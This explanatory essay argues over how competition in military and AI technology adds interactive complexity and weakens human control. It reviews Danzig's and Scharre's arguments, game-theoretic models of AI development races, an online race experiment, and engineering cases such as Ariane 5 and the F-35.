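# How competition in technology adds complexity and weakens human control

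## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Companies and governments that compete over a technology usually gain by having it sooner than their rivals, or in a more capable form. Writers on military technology, industrial accidents and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that this competition also leaves the competitors with systems too complicated to control. These systems include missile batteries, stock exchanges, airliners and AI models.

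The argument is a series of causal steps. Competition rewards whoever has more capability first, where capability means a system's functions, speed, reach and degree of automation. Competitors therefore add functions and automation, which interact in ways nobody planned. They are short of time for testing, so engineers' understanding lags behind what is already in service. The people responsible for the system then lose some of their ability to predict, direct or stop it. One can accept any of these steps and doubt the next. For example, a firm may race and still build something simple, and many firms test complicated machines thoroughly before selling them.

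### The terms, with a car as the example

Suppose two manufacturers sell family cars to the same buyers. One introduces a cruise control that keeps a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic. The other copies it and adds a function that steers the car along the middle of its lane. Soon both companies offer both functions, and each function works as designed. Then, on a motorway, the vehicle in front swerves around a broken-down lorry while the driver, who has had nothing to do for half an hour, is looking at the radio. The cruise control no longer detects a moving vehicle ahead, so it accelerates to the set speed, and the lane function keeps the car pointed at the lorry.

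A *technology race* is a contest in which competitors gain by being earlier or more capable than their rivals, and so lose something by delaying. The two manufacturers are in a race if a year of further testing would lose them buyers, but not if the buyers would wait, even if their products are similar.

The trouble on the motorway comes from *interactive complexity*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow described in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A system has it when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers and operators did not plan or cannot see. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from engineering disasters, explains in safety engineers' terms that accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification, because safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers who checked the cruise control and the lane function separately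 would not have found the problem.

*Tight coupling* means that one event leads to the next so quickly or directly that there is little time or slack to intervene. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake travels 60 metres in that time. The same two functions can interact in the same unplanned way in a car moving slowly through a car park, but there the driver has time to stop.

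*Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot tell from a system's design or displays why it behaves as it does. Software that has learned from examples to tell a lorry from an empty road has no written rule that an engineer can look up. MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) warns that even a model's designers may not know which factors drive its decisions, and that developers keep changing the model and its data. For example, in a fatal crash in 2016, the software of a Tesla on Autopilot confused the white side of a lorry with bright sky, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018).

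Adding a safeguard does not always help. Suppose the manufacturer fits a device that brakes hard whenever the driver looks away. This adds a function that can interact with the other two, and the driver behind may not expect the sudden braking. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, warns that well-meant safety measures can make accidents more likely, either by increasing coupling and complexity or by centralising a system, which makes it brittle. Systems with different owners also interact. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), a Washington think tank, observed that a single car gets one person somewhere faster, but a world full of cars has gridlock and smog.

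Loss of control can be partial. If a car behaves unexpectedly but its brakes still work, the driver has failed to predict it but can still stop it. Another driver may see a lorry ahead and know a collision is coming, but be unable to brake in time. The manufacturer may understand the fault within a week and still need months to correct every car on the road. The term therefore covers much more than the runaway machines of fiction, and anyone who blames competition for a loss of control should specify who lost which ability, and for how long.

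### Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, applied these ideas to military competition in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He did not dispute that the United States should seek technological superiority over its adversaries, but he argued that superiority is not the same as security, because a country can be ahead of every rival and still be harmed by what it has built. Based on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, he expected complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies to bring accidents, sabotage and emergent effects (behaviour of the whole that no part shows alone). He predicted that the American security establishment would lose control of its creations "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways", though not necessarily in one final catastrophe.

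Deterrence, a common justification for being ahead in technology, does not prevent accidents. The threat of retaliation gives an enemy a reason not to attack, but it does not fix a faulty sensor or keep a friendly officer from misreading a display.

Proliferation makes matters worse. Rivals nearly always acquire a new technology soon after its inventors do, and Danzig saw two consequences. More systems are in use and can interact, and some belong to organisations with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets than the American ones. There is some evidence for the difference in standards. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that the Soviet and Russian submarine force has had a much higher accident rate than the American one.

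Danzig concluded that progress towards superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control, but he conceded that nobody can reliably estimate how large that risk is. His claim is therefore only about the direction of the risk, and a reader who thinks that superiority prevents wars could accept it and still prefer to be ahead, as Danzig more or less does. He had little faith in a human in the loop, a person who must approve what a machine does, and put his hopes in better preparation. He argued that designers should plan for failure and recovery from the start, since control is very hard to regain once an organisation depends on a technology. He also thought the military should give accidents some of the planning effort that it gives to enemies. Finally, he wanted the United States to agree on reporting systems, shared controls and contingency plans with its opponents, because a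 pathogen or computer virus released by mistake would spread across borders.

The report also reproduces six questions from Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, for the agency to consider before it starts a new programme. They include how long a rival nation would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if somebody stole it. None is directly about whether the technology might do something unexpected in the hands of its own makers. That is odd, given that Danzig told Breaking Defense that error matters as much as malevolence.

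Danzig has not treated his own warning as a reason to hold back. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he argued that the Pentagon's rigid structure gives AI and cyber operations too little weight.

### Whether it is an arms race

Danzig wrote of a pursuit of superiority. Many others say "arms race", and Scharre, a former Army Ranger who works at CNAS, argued in 2021 that for military AI the term was wrong. (The two men are not quite independent witnesses: Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for Danzig's report and for part of Scharre's work on the article.)

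Scharre took his test for an arms race from a 1979 paper by Michael Wallace. Wallace defined an arms race as simultaneous and abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. The nations must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and strength, but did not meet the one about spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

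The comparison is a little loose, since 0.7 per cent is a share of the budget and Wallace's test concerns growth. But a small item can grow quickly without adding much to the total. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research, its whole budget would have grown by less than 1 per cent, so Scharre was right by Wallace's definition.

Five years later, the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics in contested areas, against $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop (2026). This is a fourfold rise, and by a rough calculation the increase alone would add nearly 4 per cent to the whole defence budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a much larger jump for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from $225.9 million received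 the year before to $54.6 billion requested. That comparison is misleading because the new request gathers all of the department's spending on unmanned systems in one place, as Task & Purpose reported. Not all drone spending is spending on AI, and the money had only been requested. Most of it depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget procedure in Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

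Total military spending, Wallace's measure, did not show an arms race in 2025. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent and China's rose by 7.4 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The American fall came mostly from the absence of new military aid to Ukraine, and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quotes a SIPRI researcher who expected it to be short-lived. The full American request for 2027 was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current budget. If Congress granted it, the United States would easily pass Wallace's threshold, but China, at its 2025 rate, would not, and the definition requires both countries to pass it. Scharre's spending figure is therefore out of date, but his conclusion still holds for now.

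Scharre called the competition a security dilemma, the political scientists' term for a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe. He saw two dangers in it. The first is that each side may automate to react faster than the other, until the fighting moves too fast for commanders to control. He did not think this was close, and said in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that it might take several decades. The second is that a military may cut testing short to field a system before its rival does.

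A government that wrongly believes it is in a race has the same reason to hurry as one that is right, which is why Scharre wanted officials to stop talking about an arms race. The label is hard to get rid of. In the same month as that interview, Defense One (2025) presented a conversation with Scharre under a title in which he "explains the global AI arms race".

Other critics think the label serves a purpose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how policymakers and industry leaders use it to resist regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher judgement, that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and that the real race is between mostly American companies. By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats a contest between the two countries to build superintelligence as a danger that both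 have a vital interest in preventing.

The argument about complexity does not depend on who is right in this dispute. It requires only competitors who lose something by delaying, which is true of companies as well as states. But this definition is so broad that it covers nearly every competitive market, including many that produce safe products. Showing that competitors were in a race therefore explains very little about why something went wrong.

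### Races, complexity and the link between them

People who make the argument tend to conflate three claims: that races raise risk, that complexity raises risk, and that races raise risk by adding complexity. Only the third describes the causal chain set out at the beginning, and a person can accept the first two without accepting it.

A little notation helps. Let R be the risk of a serious accident, r the intensity of the race, and c the interactive complexity of the system, which may itself depend on r. Then

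dR/dr = ∂R/∂r + (∂R/∂c) × (dc/dr)

The term ∂R/∂r is the direct effect of racing on risk, such as the risk from skipping a test on a simple machine. The product is the effect of racing through complexity. It multiplies the risk that each addition to complexity brings by the amount of complexity the race adds. If either factor is zero, racing adds no risk through complexity, though it may still be dangerous in other ways.

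Much of the evidence that races are dangerous does not concern the technology they produce. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), arms races within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, though they do not reliably cause it. But wars can start without any machine behaving unexpectedly. Scharre's own example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic phenomenon called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The case is a good warning about haste, but it does not show competition weakening control by adding complexity, because the engineers knew of the phenomenon and had planned the tests. The deadline that the programme manager blamed was also for funding, and was not set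 by a rival's progress. Such pressure often comes from within a country. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* points to competition between the armed services and to programme managers who oversell their projects to win resources.

Complexity can do harm even without a race. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) observes that any complex and hazardous technology can have results that its designers and operators did not intend. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of military software accidents in the way armed forces buy and develop their systems. Those practices could be bad even in a country with no rivals.

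Engineers held complexity down during at least one race, the American and Soviet nuclear build-up, which is one of Scharre's two classic examples of an arms race. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson (2019) credits the avoidance of nuclear catastrophe partly to conservative engineering, which kept unnecessarily complex software out of the critical functions of nuclear command and control. If Leveson is right, designers kept dc/dr close to zero where it mattered most, and racing does not force complexity on every part of a system.

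A case supports the whole chain only if the system would have been simpler, or better understood, without the rival, and the simpler system would not have failed in the same way. Danzig's example of the outbreak of the First World War, which Breaking Defense retells, comes fairly close, although it involves no computers. The great powers of 1914 had railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation, and each feared that the other side would deploy first. Germany's plans had become so interwoven that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no, because the change would throw the army into chaos. Pressure for speed had helped to produce a plan that, according to the generals, the man formally in charge could not alter. Nobody tried to alter it, so the example is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would have been.

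## Why rivals accept risk to add capability sooner

Economists and philosophers who study technology races are interested in cases where all the competitors understand the danger and accept it because the alternative is to lose. These cases differ from those of a company that skips a safety test, which may be careless or may not know what its product can do. The researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

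### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), an early and much-cited paper, models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

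A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, because a disaster is worth nothing to it. But if it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − D. The second team therefore compares two amounts. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. If it overtakes, it gets a working AI of its own with a probability of about s − D. Overtaking pays if

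s − D > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > D/e

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so its AI causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time. The second team gets a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which is worth no more, so it stays behind. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the second team could win with just under 0.4, which is more than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If the enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80 per cent, although the teams' technology has not changed.

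Both teams in this example understand the danger. The leader accepts a 60 or 80 per cent risk of disaster because being more careful would let an even less careful rival win. When the two teams are level, D is 0 and the winner's safety is also 0, however slight the enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal probability, from between 0 and a maximum µ. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities produce a disaster 67 per cent of the time, and five teams 83 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk to about 42 per cent. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

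The risk in this model is always lowest when the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. For two teams at full enmity, this ignorance lowers the risk from 67 per cent to 50 per cent. Information raises the risk because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions.

The model assumes that every precaution slows a company down, so it applies only to precautions that take more time than they save. A test that finds a fault early may save a company months of repairs, and a rival would then gain no advantage by skipping it.

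### When danger restrains the rivals

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another, but real companies can watch a rival and change their speed. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to.

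Their model has two firms, each of which can develop its technology at any speed from 0 to 1 and change that speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1, and determines how much capability is safe. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate may rise, but never falls, as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

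Fudenberg and Koh asked which of two patterns of behaviour can be an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. In the first, both firms race at full speed forever. In the second, which they call pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance at speed g, the same speed as safety knowledge.

Whether a firm accepts the risk depends on how much growth it would give up by slowing down. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. When both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. When both slow down to a fraction g of the racing rate, their profits grow at g(α − β), so each gives up (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single constant rate, which they call the effective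 hazard, and compare it with these two losses.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds for the effective hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the danger is too small to be worth avoiding, so racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so pacing can be an equilibrium but permanent racing cannot. Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

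In this middle region, the firms can be stuck racing even though both would rather pace. Suppose that the effective hazard is 0.9 and that the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Per unit of its starting profit, each firm then gets 0.4 if both pace and about 0.3448 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, gets 0.3396, slightly less than if it had raced all along. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

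More danger can make the leader more restrained, for two reasons. A disaster would ruin the leader along with everyone else, and the leader can reduce the danger alone, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm's technology. A leader who waits at the threshold removes the danger until the rival catches up. By contrast, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who becomes more careful only lets a less careful team win.

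Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a gloomier conclusion about a race between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. In Tan's model, both sides suffer the same ruin whoever causes it, so the prospect of ruin gives neither side a reason to wait instead of moving first. Whether fear of a disaster slows a race thus depends less on the size of the disaster than on whether one competitor can make it less likely by holding back.

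Restraint also has to come early, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems already above the threshold keep creating risk while their owners pause. If safety knowledge is far behind, a leader would have to wait a long time, lose growth and still live with the danger, so it keeps racing even under the pacing strategy.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In a second version of the model, a firm's new technology becomes visible to its rival, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly works at full speed while its rival keeps to speed g builds a lead during that delay. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival notices. The rival can then race, but it does not get those three months back. The firms can keep pacing however long the delay if the hazard is very high, only with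 a short enough delay if the hazard is in the middle region, and not at all if it is low. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on what they are building.

The earlier result that ignorance is safest applies to teams that choose only once, because they can use information about their rivals only to work out how many precautions to drop. Firms that compete repeatedly can use it to catch a rival who breaks an understanding, and the prospect of being caught gives each firm a reason to keep to it. Companies that release a new product every few months are closer to this repeated competition, while a state that expects one decisive breakthrough may be closer to a team that chooses once.

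### More rivals, and a common speed limit

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued in May, focuses on the number of competitors. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI brings doom but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of doom once a firm reaches AGI goes up.

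*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also describes a critical market size above which firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The paper lists mergers and a cautious public competitor among the policies that could help in some circumstances. Competition authorities usually try to prevent mergers between leading firms, so they would have to change their approach considerably to allow them.

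Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the difference between racing and an agreed speed. In Gan's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hoped to gain. If there is no catastrophe, a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower company knows more about how to handle each level of capability when it reaches it.

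| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

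The common rule is the research share that would be best for the three companies together. A single company has two reasons to go faster. It counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and it wants the prize. Gan measures the difference by calculating how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard to be worthwhile. Under the common rule, the reduction would have to be 0.25 per cent, which only makes up for receiving the money a month later. For a racing company, it would have to be 8.3 per cent, of which 7.5 percentage points come from wanting the prize.

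These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. Gan also adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies spent half their computing power on research, which is mostly why the prize accounts for so much of the 8.3 per cent. Only the figures for the other cases are results, and they depend on the same assumptions.

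Some of these results are hard to believe. Under the unlimited common rule, the companies spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability research and still reach the end in 69 months, because their total computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. It grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time, and it is not obvious who would pay for that growth while research had almost stopped.

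If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule still helps, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, the companies do not choose the assumed research share, however strongly they compete. These results also depend on safety knowledge growing with time. If it did not grow, neither the racing companies nor a common rule would slow the takeoff, since a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure.

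Even if the exact numbers are wrong, two results show how rivals' reactions can offset the benefit of a safety measure. When one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the other two are free to respond, those two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same cut would achieve if it bound all three. When every company has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the companies feel safer and raise their research share to 75 per cent, so the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on audits, will not slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

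Gan's other remedy is for every company to publish its capability findings at once, so that none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan admits that in practice publication comes late, is incomplete and also reaches foreign rivals.

### An experiment with 338 people

None of these models shows that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 338 online participants who played a race in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5.

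Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further then won a prize of 100, or the two shared it if they were level.

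At the end of the game, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, with a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds ran a 20 per cent risk.

The sensible choice depends heavily on the maximum risk of a setback. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 121.6 if there is no setback. That strategy averages about 109 units when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, nearly twice as much as playing Safe, but only about 12 when it is 90 per cent. Even so, participants often chose Unsafe at all three maximum risk levels.

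Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied an unsafe rival. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The result was statistically strong, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002 in two versions of the analysis. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

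The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in the other. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was, if anything, slightly in the opposite direction. The word "Drives" in the title is also too strong, since Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and do not show that one round's choice caused the next.

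The experiment is also a poor test of the models because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everybody. If anything, people ought to be more cautious when they bear all the harm themselves than when others share it. Players still took the risk often, which suggests that a prize for being first is a powerful temptation, or that people playing online for small sums do not consider probabilities carefully.

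Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. According to the same paper's review of older tournament experiments, people often take greater risks when doing so improves their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner takes nearly everything. Those contests involved no technology, but they support the idea that a contest's structure can change how much risk people accept.

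### When safety pays

The main objection to this argument is that careless companies often lose. Buyers avoid products that hurt people, courts award damages, and regulators withdraw licences. If these penalties are large enough, skipping precautions makes a company fall behind.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include the objection in their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster also incurs a penalty of 0.5, half the value of success. The lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, as before. The leader can now choose a safety of 0.8. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to about 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. It would also get 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. The penalty doubles the leader's safety even though the lead and enmity are the same. Even two level teams would choose a safety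 of 0.5, compared with zero without the penalty.

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that races to the bottom in safety are extremely common. Their examples include American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. They argue that these races happened because someone other than the company paid for accidents, and because buyers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended once regulation made companies bear the cost.

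Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious about putting its cars on the road and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and at the time of the essay it faced lawsuits and regulators' inquiries whose outcome was unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped companies succeed and did not merely coincide with success.

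Four companies are a small sample, and regulators revoked Cruise's licence, so the example is better evidence for regulation than for competition. It also concerns a product whose accidents are sudden, visible and usually easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor also give an opposite case. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, which critics blame for many social ills. Researchers still dispute how much harm these algorithms do, so it is difficult to hold any one company responsible. Even in aviation, which has had visible accidents and strict regulators for decades, Boeing produced the 737 MAX, whose design contributed to two fatal crashes.

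They are also sceptical that countries will race to the bottom. Accidents from a badly regulated technology happen mostly at home, so a government that neglects safety harms its own citizens first. They compare AI with nuclear power, which did not set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. Many countries held nuclear power back because people feared local accidents. They add that the United States does not seem to be giving up regulation to beat China, since its state legislatures considered about 700 bills on AI in 2024 alone.

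Narayanan and Kapoor state two limits to their argument. They leave out military AI, the subject of Danzig's warning, where there are no ordinary buyers and much of the work is secret. They also consider companies that put AI to use, not those that develop more capable systems. Fudenberg, Koh and Gan model development, and assume that a more capable system can be dangerous before any customer can reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument will convince readers who think AI does its damage mainly in use, but readers who expect development itself to cause very large damage will doubt that anyone would be left to sue. Tan agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on little except liability as a remedy, since private liability would restrain the rivals in Tan's model even though the prospect of shared ruin does not.

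### A risk that everybody can read

These models explain why competitors might knowingly accept a risk, but not where the risk comes from. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team directly chooses its probability of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast the hazard rises above it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms spend resources on safety. The participants in the experiment could see their accumulated risk on a screen.

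None of the models includes complexity. Gan comes closest, with a separate hazard for training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, but the companies take that hazard into account too when they choose their speed. The models give reasons to expect that the risk, R, rises with the intensity of the race, r. They do not show whether any of the increase comes through the complexity of the system, c. A team could choose a low s either by building something complicated that it does not understand or by building something simple and leaving off the guard rail.

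The omission matters most for the hopeful result that danger can restrain rivals, because firms respond to the hazard they believe they face. In the example with costs of 0.5 and 1, two firms that knew the true effective hazard was 1.2 would not race permanently. But they would race if their systems were so complicated that both firms estimated the hazard at 0.4.

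## How added functions make a system harder to predict

Two careful firms could misjudge a hazard that badly because the number of ways a system can behave grows much faster than the number of its functions. Suppose a system has n functions, each either on or off. It then has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of functions and 2^n possible combinations of settings. Going from 10 functions to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 and the number of combinations from 1,024 to 1,048,576.

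Adding a twenty-first function to a system creates only 20 new pairs of functions, but it doubles the number of possible combinations, because each earlier combination can now occur with the new function on or off. An engineer who checked one combination per second without stopping would need about 17 minutes for ten functions, 12 days for 20 and 34 years for 30.

Most of these combinations are harmless. A car's radio does not affect its windscreen wipers, so nobody needs to test the two together. Problems come from functions that seem separate but affect each other, like the cruise control and the lane function.

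### How separate functions come to interact

One common reason is that functions draw on the same resource. The F-35, the American stealth fighter, needs electrical power and cooling for its electronics, and both come from systems that depend on the engine. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, new functions will need more power and cooling than the programme originally projected. The engine has to work harder than its makers intended and wears out sooner, even if the new function, such as a radar, exchanges no data with it. Programme officials estimate that this extra wear adds $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost.

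Old code can also contain assumptions that nobody remembers. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster. The number became too large, which shut down the backup guidance unit and then the main one, since both ran the same software. Ariane 5 did not need this calculation after liftoff.

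Safety devices are parts too, and they can fail in their own ways. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan as a precaution came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Software tends to accumulate such problems with age. The computer scientist Meir Lehman, who studied how IBM's large programs changed, formulated several "laws" from the 1970s onwards. According to one, a program used in the real world must keep changing or its users will find it less satisfactory. According to another, a program that keeps changing becomes more complex unless somebody works to hold its complexity steady or reduce it.

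"Law" is too strong a word for a generalisation that began with a small number of programs. Lehman's exception is also important, because programmers can remove unused functions, rewrite tangled code and separate parts that have grown together. The process Lehman describes does not require competition, since a company without competitors would still get requests from its customers. But competition can speed it up by bringing more requests and leaving less time for this cleanup.

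### The F-35

Lockheed Martin began producing the F-35 in 2006, but the military did not finish the aircraft's initial operational testing until September 2023. Programme officials told GAO that building the aircraft while still developing it, known as concurrency, was the main reason for its departures from the contract's specifications. By March 2025 there had been 830 different departures, and 475 were still open. Many of GAO's examples are parts that crack, corrode or wear out early. These are good evidence against building before testing, but a simple machine could have the same defects, so they are not evidence about complexity.

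In 2018, the F-35 programme planned to add 66 capabilities to the aircraft by 2026 in an upgrade called Block 4, including new weapons, radar improvements and a system for avoiding collisions. Those 66 capabilities form 2,145 pairs that could interact. Officials later added some capabilities and removed others, and by 2021 the estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion. Officials now expect to finish a smaller version in 2031 at the earliest.

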